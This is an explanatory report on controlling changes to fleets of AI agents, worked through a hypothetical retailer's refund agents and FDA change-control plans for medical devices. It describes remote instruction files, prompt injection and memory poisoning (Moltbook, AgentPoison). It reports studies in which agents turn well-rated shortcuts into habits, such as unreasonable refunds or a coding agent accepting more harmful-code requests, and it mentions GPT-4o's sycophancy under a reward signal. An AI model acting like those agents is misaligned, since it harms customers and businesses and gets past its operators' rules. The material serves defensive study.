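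Each agent's owner approved this arrangement once, at installation. After that, whoever controlled the file could change what all the agents did on their next visit. Willison warned that Moltbook's owner might abuse this power, or that someone might compromise the site.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, compared 41 archived snapshots and found six changes to Moltbook's instructions during 40 days in which over 120,000 agents posted. In one version, the interval between checks was 30 minutes. After the site redesigned its heartbeat file around the start of March, posts per day fell by half. New rate limits and content filters changed behaviour immediately. Advice to upvote good posts had little effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist agents followed on each visit.

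This evidence comes from the timing of changes on a live site, so other causes may have contributed. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites a separate analysis by Eziz, who found that agents' posting times didn't reliably follow the four-hour schedule. People were also involved. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* counted about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million agent credentials, an average of 88 per owner.

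The security company Wiz also found that anyone on the internet could read and write to Moltbook's database. Its researchers confirmed that they could alter live posts, as Fortune (2026) reports. Someone could therefore have shown visiting agents new text without editing the heartbeat file. OpenClaw offered little protection because it had no layer that separated an owner's instructions from malicious ones in outside text, as Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* explains.

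ClawHub, a registry of OpenClaw skills, warns that its review of the Moltbook skill did not cover the remote file, which could change an agent's behaviour later. It advises owners to enable the recurring task only if they review the remote files and pin them to a checked version, and to require confirmation before public actions. Operators can go further by writing their own checklist. For an experiment on Moltbook, *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) gave every agent the same custom seven-step HEARTBEAT.md and varied only the short prompt that started each session.

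The retailer could face the same problem if its refund agents fetched a courier's instructions for damaged parcels every hour. The courier could then change how 10,000 agents handle claims without anyone at the retailer approving the new text. The retailer's software could instead download the file, compare it with the last approved copy and hold any changes for a person to review. Agents would keep using the approved copy in the meantime, so they might follow a procedure that the courier had already replaced.

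### Releases and quick edits

The length limit in Claude Code is a good argument for treating every prompt edit as a release, with review, testing and a version record. The limit was two short sentences with a reasonable purpose, but weeks of narrower testing missed the harm it caused. Lee and colleagues found that the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, so operators can't safely exempt small edits.

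Testing every edit properly takes many test cases, though. Suppose the refund agents succeed on 80% of cases and an edit lowers that by 3 percentage points. If the retailer tests each version on a separate random sample of *n* cases, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is roughly √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / *n*). With 100 cases per version, that is 5.7 points, so chance could easily hide the drop. Reducing the standard error to 1.5 points, half the size of the drop, takes about 1,400 cases per version.

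Quick prompt edits are easiest to justify when the fault is in the weights, since training a new model takes far longer than changing a prompt. OpenAI used one as a stopgap while it prepared to roll back GPT-4o in 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a milder case, in which its models began to mention goblins and similar creatures in their metaphors, partly because a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality favoured such words. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time researchers found the cause. Staff noticed the habit when they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and added an instruction to suppress it. The instruction contained the fault in Codex, but the lasting remedy was to remove the reward signal and filter the training data.

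Quick edits can also take several attempts. In July 2025, when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI added a line to the prompt telling it not to trust outside sources about its identity and to avoid searching in such cases. xAI later added the words "even when asked", as Willison records.

The harmful edits at Anthropic and xAI were meant to shorten waits, cut costs, make answers briefer or steer what a chatbot said, so delaying them for review would have done little harm. The GPT-4o edit, by contrast, responded to a fault that was already affecting users. This difference supports running full release checks by default and using a faster route only when waiting would do more harm than an untested edit. Even on the faster route, a second person can approve the text within minutes, and the operator can restrict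 the edit to the affected model, record it and run the full tests afterwards. An expiry date would force someone to decide whether the instruction is still needed when the fleet moves to new weights.

Sometimes the operator can avoid writing new instructions under pressure. If refund agents start approving claims they should reject, the retailer can lower the limit in the refund tool from $200 to zero. This stops automatic payments whatever the model proposes, and staff can handle claims by hand in the meantime. The operator can also restore an earlier prompt, but an old prompt may not be safe. xAI had already retired the instructions that caused Grok's failure in July 2025.

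## Updates to shared memory and retrieval data

Changes to a fleet's instructions start with someone at the operator, but an agent can change shared memory while handling a customer's refund. Suppose a refund agent approves a claim for a crushed blender without asking for a photograph, and the customer gives the agent five stars. The agent saves a note that it skipped the photograph and the customer was pleased. Another agent, handling a claim for a damaged parcel, finds the note and skips the photograph too. If enough agents do the same, the fleet stops asking for photographs, even though the retailer still requires them and nobody has edited the instructions.

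### A lesson's route through Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for running other companies' agents. Each session starts with an empty context, and whatever the agent learned is lost when the session ends unless the operator has attached a memory store. The store appears as a folder, which the agent reads and edits with its ordinary file tools. When the refund agent saves its note, the service copies the file to the store and keeps it in sync across the sessions that share the store.

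If the operator has made a store read-only, the file system rejects any write the model proposes. A session can use up to eight stores, so the retailer could attach a read-only store of approved procedures and a writable one for notes. No agent could then alter the approved rule about photographs, but an agent could still follow a note that contradicts it.

Every change to an entry adds a record, called a memory version, to the store's history. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* lists who or what can make a change: an agent's session, an API key, a service account (an identity used by software) or a human user. For the note about photographs, the version would identify the session but not the person or key that started it. Staff could open that session's transcript and find the blender case. Transcripts also record when an agent reads a file, so staff could search them for later sessions that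 opened the note.

Anthropic may delete versions from this history after 30 days, although it always keeps the recent versions of entries that still exist. The service has no restore command, so an operator has to retrieve an earlier version's text and write it into the store again. This is easy for a single bad note but becomes laborious once other notes build on it.

A store holds at most 10,000 entries. If the retailer's fleet writes 1,000 notes a day, an empty store fills up in ten days and then rejects further notes. Someone has to merge and prune entries before then, and Anthropic offers a way to have a model do this.

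Anthropic offers a research preview of memory consolidation, which it calls "dreaming." According to *Dreams*, each job takes one memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. A model merges duplicate entries, replaces outdated or contradicted ones with the latest value, and adds patterns it finds across the sessions. It writes the result to a new store and leaves the original unchanged. A job usually takes between a few minutes and a few hours.

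Consolidating notes can turn records of past decisions into rules. Suppose 40 notes in the retailer's memory store each accurately describe a damage claim that an agent approved without a photograph. In some cases, the courier had already confirmed the damage. A model that merges the notes might write a single rule that agents should approve claims for courier damage without a photograph. The rule is shorter and easier to find than the notes, but it omits the circumstances that justified the exceptions, and nobody at the retailer approved it.

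Preferring the latest value can also preserve an error. If the retailer shortens its refund window to 30 days and an agent working from an old email later records 60, the newer entry is wrong. Checking the transcripts may not reveal the error either, because a single job can take only 100 of them, while a fleet that completes a million tasks a day, with one session per task, produces a million transcripts a day.

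According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 2026), developers can let dreaming update memory automatically or review the changes first. The developer guide describes only the second option, in which the operator inspects the new store and then attaches it to future sessions or discards it. An operator could still write software that attaches every new store without review, and would be strongly tempted to, because reading 10,000 entries at 30 seconds each takes 83 hours. Comparing the new store with the old one would reduce the reading, but dreaming reorganises entries as well as correcting them, so much of the text may show up as changed.

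Operators accept these risks because shared learning can be valuable. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the e-commerce company Rakuten credits memory with 97% fewer first-pass errors and 27% lower costs. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, found its agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming. These are the customers' own figures, and neither announcement gives the baselines.

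### How Tencent and Salesforce treat a wrong entry

In August 2026, Tencent released a beta of Team Memory, which lets a team's agents draw on the same chat history, procedures, documents and code indexes. New items are private by default, and someone has to decide to share them, according to *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026). Each item also has an owner, a version, a status and a usage history, according to a company press release, *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (AAP). Under this scheme, the refund agent's note would stay private until someone shared it with the team.

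The product offers less help once the note is shared. Kerner found nothing in Tencent's documentation about correcting or expiring a fact that other agents have already used, or about resolving a disagreement between two agents' memories. The retailer might be able to see from the usage history who had relied on the note, but it would have to devise its own procedure for correcting the note.

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, announced Agent Memory on 3 December 2026. *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory* (Dotson, 2026) gives the example of a customer who tells a sales agent that their company plans to expand into Europe, information that a marketing agent could later use. But the customer might have been guessing, or might change the plan a month later.

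Salesforce engineers Bhonsle, Abraham and Govindarajan had described a design for such cases in February, in *How Agentic Memory Enables Durable, Reliable AI Agents*. For each candidate memory, a pipeline adds a new entry to the store, updates or deletes an existing one, or changes nothing. A "write gate" admits only good candidates, and a "read gate" limits what an agent retrieves to entries relevant to its task. Each entry carries its source, a timestamp and a confidence score. Where sources disagree, the design ranks trusted company records above remarks in conversation. The December product may differ from this design.

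Ranking sources would settle a dispute about a purchase date, because the retailer's order database outranks a customer's recollection. It would help with the photograph note only if the system detected that the note contradicted the written procedure. A note can also add a habit that the procedures don't cover, such as offering a refund before the customer asks for one. No trusted record contradicts that note, and a high customer rating might raise its confidence score.

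### Experiments on accumulated experience

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested almost exactly this kind of lesson in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained a history of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. They inserted the history into the model's input in the format of AgentNet, a system that stores agents' past successes and failures. A language model and a person then judged whether the response had followed a well-rated habit against the interests of the user or the business.

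Across the seven models they tested, an average of 71.8% of responses were unsafe in this sense. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible and GPT-5 the least. In one medical case, Gemini reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing, because reassurance had received good feedback before. When the researchers removed the histories, none of the models gave an unsafe response, which is strong evidence that the histories caused the behaviour. However, the researchers had written the histories to contain a tempting shortcut, so 71.8% is not an estimate of the rate for ordinary notes.

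To see how such a habit develops, Shao and colleagues ran a simulated customer-service agent, based on Qwen2.5-72B, through 100 rounds of conversation and gave it 10 test requests after every 10 rounds. Its safety remained stable until round 50 but had collapsed by round 60. According to the logs, between those rounds the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then associated refunds with high ratings. That event plausibly set off the collapse, but the exact shape of the fall means little because the experiment used one older model and each answer in a 10-request test moved the score by 10 percentage points.

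A sudden change is harder to catch in a fleet than in the simulation. The retailer's agents together complete ten tasks in under a second. If they share a memory store and the retailer tests them once a night, a bad lesson saved in the morning could influence hundreds of thousands of refunds before the next test.

Stored experience can also weaken safeguards unrelated to its content. In another experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs and summarised the strategies that had worked. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before the repairs to 54.4% with those strategies in its input, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A reviewer checking each strategy for dangerous advice might have approved them all.

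Telling the models to treat memories as references and make their own decisions reduced the unsafe share in the 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4% and raised the coding agent's refusals to 66.9%. The instruction is very easy to add, so an operator has little reason to leave it out, but it restored well under half of the safety the models had lost.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that stores accurate and misleading entries together. The misleading entries are mostly correct but omit a caveat or present one experience as a general rule. The test has 108 questions asking for advice and 83 tasks that require tools such as email. Each case has three related rounds, and the software adds the agent's response to its memory after each one. In some runs, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and complains about caution.

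The team tested nine models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and three versions of Qwen3. They compared two defences. One was a safety prompt that told the model to examine retrieved material critically. The other added a tool that let the agent correct a misleading entry before responding and, for the advice questions, a web search. The table shows the share of responses that displayed the risky behaviour, averaged across the nine models.

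| Test | No defence | Safety prompt | Prompt and correction tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, first round | 76% | 55% | 38% |
| Advice, third round with biased feedback | 86% | 70% | 50% |
| Tool tasks, first round | 76% | 72% | 69% |
| Tool tasks, third round with biased feedback | 90% | 87% | 82% |

For advice, the correction tool halved the risk in the first round, but biased feedback then eroded much of the gain. Most models also became less accurate at spotting misleading entries as the rounds went on. For tool tasks, which are closer to what refund agents do, neither defence helped much.

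The likely reason is that memory caused less of the risky behavior in the tool tasks. Xie and colleagues repeated the advice questions without memory on three models, and Gemini's first-round rate fell from 67% to 27%. When they removed memory from the tool tasks, on two models, the rates barely changed. Qwen3-32B behaved riskily in 78% of cases without memory and 77% with it. Those tasks were risky even without memory, partly because the tools returned private information that an agent should not pass on. The researchers attribute much of the overall danger to memory, but their tests without memory support that only for the advice questions.

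The correction tool can also do harm. With the tool-task memories stored in A-MEM, which links and revises its entries, Qwen3-32B's first-round rate was 60.2% with no defence and 73.5% with the tool. An agent allowed to correct shared memory can make wrong corrections, and the other agents in a fleet would inherit them.

Errors in memory can also multiply. Xie and colleagues cite a study by Xiong and others, who found that agents tend to follow the experiences they retrieve, so a stored mistake leads to similar mistakes, which the software then stores. In the retailer's memory store, every refund without a photograph could produce another note about such a refund. A hundred similar notes may then come from a single bad decision, and a consolidation job that looks for recurring patterns would find a strong pattern in them.

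Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, while dreaming now runs on models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, so their percentages can't predict how a current model would behave. Even the older models differed widely. On the first round of advice questions, GPT-4o gave risky responses in 89% of cases and GPT-5 in 49%. An operator needs to test its own model with its own kind of notes, and test again when it moves to new weights, because the new model may follow the same notes differently.

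### How agents find documents

Retrieval data affects agents' behaviour through a search system, which also needs updates. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes LinkedIn's customer-support agents, which search help articles, training material and product documentation. Software first splits each document into passages so that a search can return the relevant paragraph instead of a whole manual.

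An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A search index stores the vectors and finds the ones nearest to a given query. When a refund agent searches for "blender arrived crushed", the same embedding model turns those words into a vector *q*, and the index compares it with each passage's vector *d*. A common measure is cosine similarity:

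cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A passage about goods damaged in transit can therefore rank highly without containing the word "crushed". LinkedIn combines this method with a keyword search, which is better at finding exact terms such as product codes. Another model then reorders the results, and the agent receives the top passages with their web addresses.

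Every stage can change what an agent does. Suppose the retailer's policy allows refunds within 30 days, and the next sentence exempts faulty goods. If the software splits the document between those sentences, an agent may find the limit without the exemption and reject a valid claim. A new splitting rule can cause or fix this error even if the policy stays the same.

Replacing the embedding model affects every stored vector, because each model assigns its own meaning to the positions in a vector. In a simplified example with two-number vectors, the old model represents a passage about damaged parcels as (1, 0). The new model would represent both that passage and a query about a crushed blender as (0, 1). The query's similarity to the stored vector is 0, so the search misses the right passage. Once the operator has processed the passage again with the new model, the similarity is 1. Real vectors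 have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and two models may produce vectors of different lengths, which the index can't compare.

The operator therefore has to re-index by running every passage through the new embedding model and building a new index. With 5 million passages at 200 a second, this takes about seven hours. Until the new index is ready, the fleet can keep using the old model with the old index, and the operator can then switch both together. Documents that change during those hours have to go into both indexes. Even a flawless rebuild will rank some passages differently, so refund agents may start acting on different paragraphs of a policy, even though nobody has edited it. The operator therefore needs to test the new index as a change in its own right.

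### Stale, conflicting and planted documents

A search can miss the most recent rule because the rule's wording doesn't resemble the query. *Agents everywhere, memory nowhere* (Reynar, 2026), an essay for a software vendor, describes a hypothetical message that changes a company's returns policy without using the words "return policy". An agent that searches for the policy retrieves the old announcement. A person scanning the results might notice something odd, but an agent usually takes the best match and continues with its task.

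LinkedIn reduces this risk by directing searches to the latest snapshot of its content after each refresh. Superseded articles remain on file but no longer appear in results. Every document also carries tags for its product line, language and date, which the software can use to restrict a search. These tags could stop a refund agent in Ohio from applying the retailer's German terms, but they can't help when the current snapshot itself contains an outdated article.

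Two documents in the same snapshot may also contradict each other. If one gives a refund window of 30 days and another gives 60, which one an agent applies may depend on the order of the search results or the customer's wording, and two customers with identical claims may get different answers. The operator can rank its sources, as Salesforce's engineers propose for memory, so that the published policy always takes precedence over an email. Removing the lower-ranked document is safer still, because an agent can't act on a passage that the search doesn't return.

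Someone may also plant a false document. Anyone who can add text to a source that agents search can influence their actions without access to the model or its instructions. Xie and colleagues cite earlier research called AgentPoison, in which poisoned memory caused agents to misuse their tools even though the model had not been retrained. Shared memory increases this risk because an agent may copy a customer's claims into a note that other agents later treat as the company's own experience. A record of each entry's source helps staff find such notes, and the operator can keep outsiders' text out of the stores that supply procedures. If both measures fail, the refund tool's $200 limit still applies.

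Most fleets search a single shared index, so a new document becomes available to every agent at once unless the operator maintains separate snapshots of the index for different groups of agents.

### LinkedIn's versioned alternative

LinkedIn doesn't let its support agents write lasting memories. An agent keeps short-term notes during a conversation, but nothing passes directly from one session to the next. Wang and colleagues explain that longer-lived knowledge enters only through versioned artefacts that have passed an evaluation, such as prompts, retrieval settings and content snapshots.

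LinkedIn's system still learns from experience, but in batches. Evaluation software scores conversations on criteria such as whether the retrieved documents support the answer and whether the answer is complete. An optimiser then generates candidate prompts, combines parts of the best ones, makes small changes and tests the results, repeating this over several generations. It discards any candidate that violates the company's business rules, even if it scores well otherwise. The remaining candidates must pass regression checks before LinkedIn releases them in stages. The cycle usually runs weekly, but new content or a detected regression can trigger an extra one.

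At the retailer, refunds issued without photographs would appear in the logs but could not directly influence other agents. Other agents would adopt the practice only if a candidate prompt included it and passed every check. If the retailer had set a fixed business rule requiring photographs, the optimiser would discard that candidate.

LinkedIn compared the new system with its old one, which used a handwritten prompt and a fixed search process, in a two-week trial on live traffic. With the new system, users resolved 42.7% of product questions without a human, up from 33.7%, and 66.6% of cancellations, up from 61.9%. On a smaller set of 356 decisions for each system, the share of conversations sent to the right human team rose from 38.2% to 68.8%. The new system also had better prompts, searches that the agent could start itself, and continuous evaluation, so the trial can't isolate the effect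 of versioned memory. LinkedIn didn't compare the system with agents that write their own memories, but the results show that a support system can improve substantially without letting agents do so.

The control depends on the quality of the evaluation. LinkedIn uses a language model as judge, whose verdicts matched human labels in 87 of 100 conversations. A judge that put customer satisfaction above all else could promote the photograph rule, much as OpenAI's reward signal from thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Bad data can also get past the checks. Wang and colleagues mention a polluted search index that took hours to rebuild. LinkedIn now redirects queries to a pool of known safe content, which shortens recovery to minutes.

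Evaluation can delay a lesson that an agent could have shared within seconds. The lesson may wait a week for the next cycle, which itself takes hours to days. If a useful lesson would prevent 50 wrong refunds a day and a false one would cause 50, holding back a useful lesson for a week would allow 350 wrong refunds, while a false lesson that went unnoticed for 30 days would cause 1,500. If the evaluation caught every false lesson, waiting would prevent more wrong refunds than it allowed once more than about 19% of lessons were false. The retailer could estimate that share by checking a random sample of its agents' notes.

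The balance depends on the kind of lesson. News that a flood has closed a courier's depot until Thursday is useless after a week, and an error in it does limited damage. Agents could share such facts immediately, with an expiry date on each. A note that changes when agents pay or what they check can do far more harm and rarely needs to spread the same day, so it belongs in the weekly evaluation. The retailer could also have the refund tool reject any damage claim without a photograph attached. A note about skipping the photograph might then waste agents' time, but it couldn't release any money.

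## How medical-device rules approve changes in advance

Companies need authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling many kinds of medical device, including software that helps doctors diagnose disease. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. A maker that wants to change the device significantly generally has to apply again.

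This works for a hip implant, but the maker of an AI device may want to retrain its model whenever it has enough new data. If every retraining needed a new application, patients would keep getting an older and possibly worse version while the FDA reviewed the new one. If no retraining needed one, the maker could replace the model the FDA had authorised with one nobody outside the company had assessed.

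In 2019, the FDA proposed letting device makers apply for changes in advance, and Congress made this law in December 2022. A maker can now submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with its application, listing the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

### Software changes and recalls

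The FDA had evidence that software changes cause faults long before AI devices became common. In *General Principles of Software Validation*, its guidance on testing software, the FDA analysed 3,140 medical-device recalls from 1992 to 1998. It attributed 242 of them (7.7%) to software failures. In 192 of those (79%), the maker had introduced the defect while changing the software after its first release.

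These figures don't show how risky a single change is, because the FDA counted recalls but not the changes that went well. Software may go through dozens of versions, so most defects could come from later versions even if each update was safer than the original release. Recent figures are less detailed. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, says 5 to 6% of AI devices have been recalled at some point, mainly because of software bugs, but it doesn't separate bugs in the original release from those introduced by updates.

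A 2024 recall shows how an update can injure people. Tandem Diabetes Care makes the t:slim X2, an insulin pump that users can monitor and partly control from a phone app. On 12 February 2024, Tandem released version 2.7 of the app for iPhones. FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* reports that the app could crash repeatedly, with the phone automatically restarting it each time. The restarts caused excessive Bluetooth traffic, which drained the pump's battery. If the pump shuts down, it stops delivering insulin, and the user's blood sugar can rise to a life-threatening level.

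By 15 April, the FDA had received 224 reports of injuries and no reports of deaths across 85,863 copies of the app. Tandem reported 107 confirmed adverse events, including two hospitalisations, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The FDA placed the recall in its most serious class.

Tandem took several attempts to repair the app, according to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:connect mobile app* (2024), which gives the cause as "Software Design Change". In March, Tandem told customers to install version 2.7.1, but in August it warned that batteries might still be draining too fast. It released version 2.8.2 on 20 August. On 9 October, nearly eight months after the faulty release, it told users to delete the app and reinstall version 2.8.2.

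The fault was in ordinary app code, not a retrained model, but agents could fail in a similar way. The app disrupted insulin delivery indirectly, by draining the pump's battery. A test of the app's screens and buttons could have missed this. Running the app and pump together for several days while recording the battery level would have been more likely to catch it.

### The three parts of a plan

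FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what the agency expects in a plan for an AI device. The recommendations aren't binding, so a maker may use another approach that satisfies the law.

A plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists the intended changes. The FDA recommends a limited number, each specific enough to test. A manufacturer might plan to retrain the model on more data of the same kind, let the device accept images from another make of scanner, or improve results for a group of patients it already covers.

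For each change, the maker states whether it will happen manually or automatically. In a manual change, a person acts, reviews or decides at some step. Software makes an automatic change by itself, as when a device keeps learning during use. The FDA is willing to consider automatic changes but regards them as more complex, and it suggests that makers limit how far such changes can go.

The maker also states whether a change is global, meaning the same for every device on the market, or local, meaning adapted to a particular hospital or patient. For local changes, the maker must explain which conditions justify the difference. Moving all 10,000 refund agents to a new snapshot would be a manual, global change. A note that an agent saves to shared memory is an automatic change, and it is global if every agent can retrieve it.

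The modification protocol describes how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers how the maker will collect new data and keep test data away from the people developing the model. Test data should generally come from several sites that didn't supply training data.
- Retraining practices specify which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a set quantity of new data.
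- Performance evaluation includes acceptance criteria that the maker fixes in advance. The maker compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which helps to catch a gradual decline over many updates. It also checks functions that the change wasn't meant to affect.
- Update procedures cover how the new version reaches devices, how users find out about it and how the maker will monitor it.

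The FDA's list of questions about update procedures includes whether the maker will have criteria or a plan for rolling back an update, "if applicable".

The third part of a plan is the impact assessment, which describes the benefits and risks of each change on its own, including the risk of bias. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. The maker has to consider effects on the rest of the device too. For Tandem's app, that would have meant considering how a crash could affect the pump.

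One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain its model to reduce false alarms without losing much sensitivity, the share of real episodes that the monitor detects. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original monitor detects 90% of episodes and the plan allows a loss of at most 2 percentage points (the non-inferiority margin). The retrained version detects 89.5% in testing, with a 95% confidence interval from 88.3% to 90.7%. It meets the sensitivity requirement because the whole interval is above 88%. With fewer test cases, the same 89.5% might have an interval from 86% to 93%, and the version would fail because its true sensitivity could be below 88%. The false-alarm rate must also fall by more than chance would explain.

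### Failed tests and unlisted changes

Every change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use and should generally keep it within its indications for use, which specify the condition and patients the device is for. In the FDA's example, the retrained monitor can predict instability before it begins. The maker can't claim this without a new application, because its plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another example, a maker retrains software that flags misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays so that it also detects collapsed lungs. The new function needs a new application even though it is as accurate as the old one.

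A maker must also follow the methods in its plan. In one FDA example, a company retrains ventilator software for a patient group named in its plan but has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the right answer), so it needs a new application too. Departing from an authorised plan can make a device legally "adulterated and misbranded", which allows the FDA to seize it or seek an injunction. Changes to the plan generally need authorisation as well.

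If a change fails its acceptance criteria, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that the final guidance applies this rule only to an "unresolvable" failure. The maker may test again if it investigates and finds a cause unrelated to the plan.

Retesting makes sense if, for example, a test file was corrupt, but repeated attempts make it easier to pass by luck. A version with a 10% chance of passing each test has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five (1 − 0.9⁵). Operators of agents would be especially tempted to try again because agents' answers vary from run to run. Requiring staff to identify and record the cause of a failure before any retest would limit this.

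### How many devices have a plan

Few device makers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025 had one (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The researchers call this a missed opportunity to improve devices. They couldn't identify what keeps makers from using the plans, since makers with differing levels of experience had obtained them.

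According to Baumhardt, one possible barrier is that a maker can use a Special 510(k), a type of application for changes to a company's own device, to revise an existing plan but not to add its first one. Some makers may also be unable to specify, before a device goes on sale, which updates they will want years later.

The FDA recommends that public documents summarise a plan's changes, testing methods, performance requirements and arrangements for informing users, though makers may withhold trade secrets. Dabek's team found a list of modifications for 90% of the 43 plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a notification plan for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four were available for 72%. Of the notification plans, 18% relied on release notes and 70% on changes to labels or instructions. A doctor who rarely rereads the instructions could easily miss an update announced there.

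The maker of Fibresolve, for example, has used its plan to update the software, which helps doctors diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis without surgery. As *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* explains, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and for specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly identifies). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and results for subgroups of patients had to be no worse than the previous version's. Fibresolve doesn't learn during use, so the maker could test the weight update in full before release.

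The FDA reissued its guidance under the same title in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe the same three parts and include rollback criteria among the update procedures. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* also lists a final guidance on PCCPs for medical devices in general. The method is spreading to other countries. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for regulators that want to adopt it, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes defined in advance, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

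The most relevant development for agents is a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. The FDA (2026) published it on 18 August 2026 and asked for views on how to assess such devices for risk, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

### A sample plan for the refund fleet

No regulator requires the retailer to write a PCCP, but the retailer could write one for internal use and have someone outside the team that runs the fleet approve it. The plan would start with the agents' intended use, which is to decide refund requests of up to $200 for goods the retailer sold, under its published policy, and to pass all other requests to staff. The table gives one permitted change for each channel, with separate rows for shared memory and retrieval data. The thresholds are illustrative.

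| Channel | Permitted change | Type | Acceptance criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Move to a newer pinned snapshot from the same model family | Manual, global | On 2,000 past cases, accuracy is at most 1 point below the original version's, with 95% confidence; new wrong payments occur in at most 0.5% of cases |
| Shared context | Reword how agents ask for a missing purchase date or photograph | Manual, global | Agents ask in at least 98% of runs where either is missing; they approve no more invalid claims than under the original wording |
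| Shared memory | Add a note that a courier's depot has closed, on a fixed form that expires after seven days | Automatic, local to parcels from that depot | Before launch, deliberately false notes cause no wrong payments in 500 test cases; after launch, staff check 100 notes a day |
| Retrieval data | Add warranty terms for a new product in an existing category | Manual, global | Searches return the right terms for at least 95% of 200 test questions; results for existing products get no worse |

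The protocol would require test cases from recent requests in every region where the retailer sells. Experienced staff would decide the correct outcome of each case, and the people who edit instructions or choose models wouldn't see the cases. If a change failed, the team would record the result and keep the current version. The plan would also list changes that always need separate approval, such as raising the $200 limit, adding a tool or letting agents save notes about when to pay.

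The weights row has two criteria because average accuracy can hide regressions. The limit on new wrong payments would block even a snapshot that was more accurate overall if more than 10 of its regressions in the 2,000 cases were payments the agents should have refused.

Meeting the criterion for memory does not rule out wrong payments. Even if false notes cause none in 500 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6% (3 divided by 500, a standard approximation for 95% confidence). The fixed form and the refund tool's own limits must therefore stay in place even after a perfect result.

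For the impact assessment, the retailer would test each of the four changes against the original fleet, then all four together. That takes five comparisons, whereas testing every combination would take 15. The team should also test some pairs of changes. For example, a new model may rely on notes more heavily than the old one, so the team should repeat the false-note test whenever the weights change.

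### Where the method strains

Refunds suit a PCCP because the task is narrow and staff can usually agree on the right outcome. An agent that writes code, answers email and books travel has no comparably narrow intended use, and nobody can set acceptance criteria for unspecified tasks. An operator could write a separate plan for each job, but would then have to restrict the agents to those jobs. The maker of the intensive-care monitor can leave the monitor's new ability out of the product's claims. A general-purpose agent may use a new ability as soon as a task requires it, so its operator has to use tool permissions to set limits that a device maker can set partly through the intended use.

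Unlike a device maker, the retailer also can't describe the model's training data or retraining practices, because another company trains the model. Its plan can therefore cover only the tests it runs on the finished snapshot. For a medical device, swapping in a new snapshot this way might exceed what a PCCP allows. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a PCCP doesn't give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted model replacement.

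Refusing a failed update can be difficult too. If a new snapshot fails and the provider retires the old one in 60 days, the retailer can't keep using the old one after that. Its plan needs a fallback it has already tested, such as a model from another provider or a procedure for staff to take over some requests.

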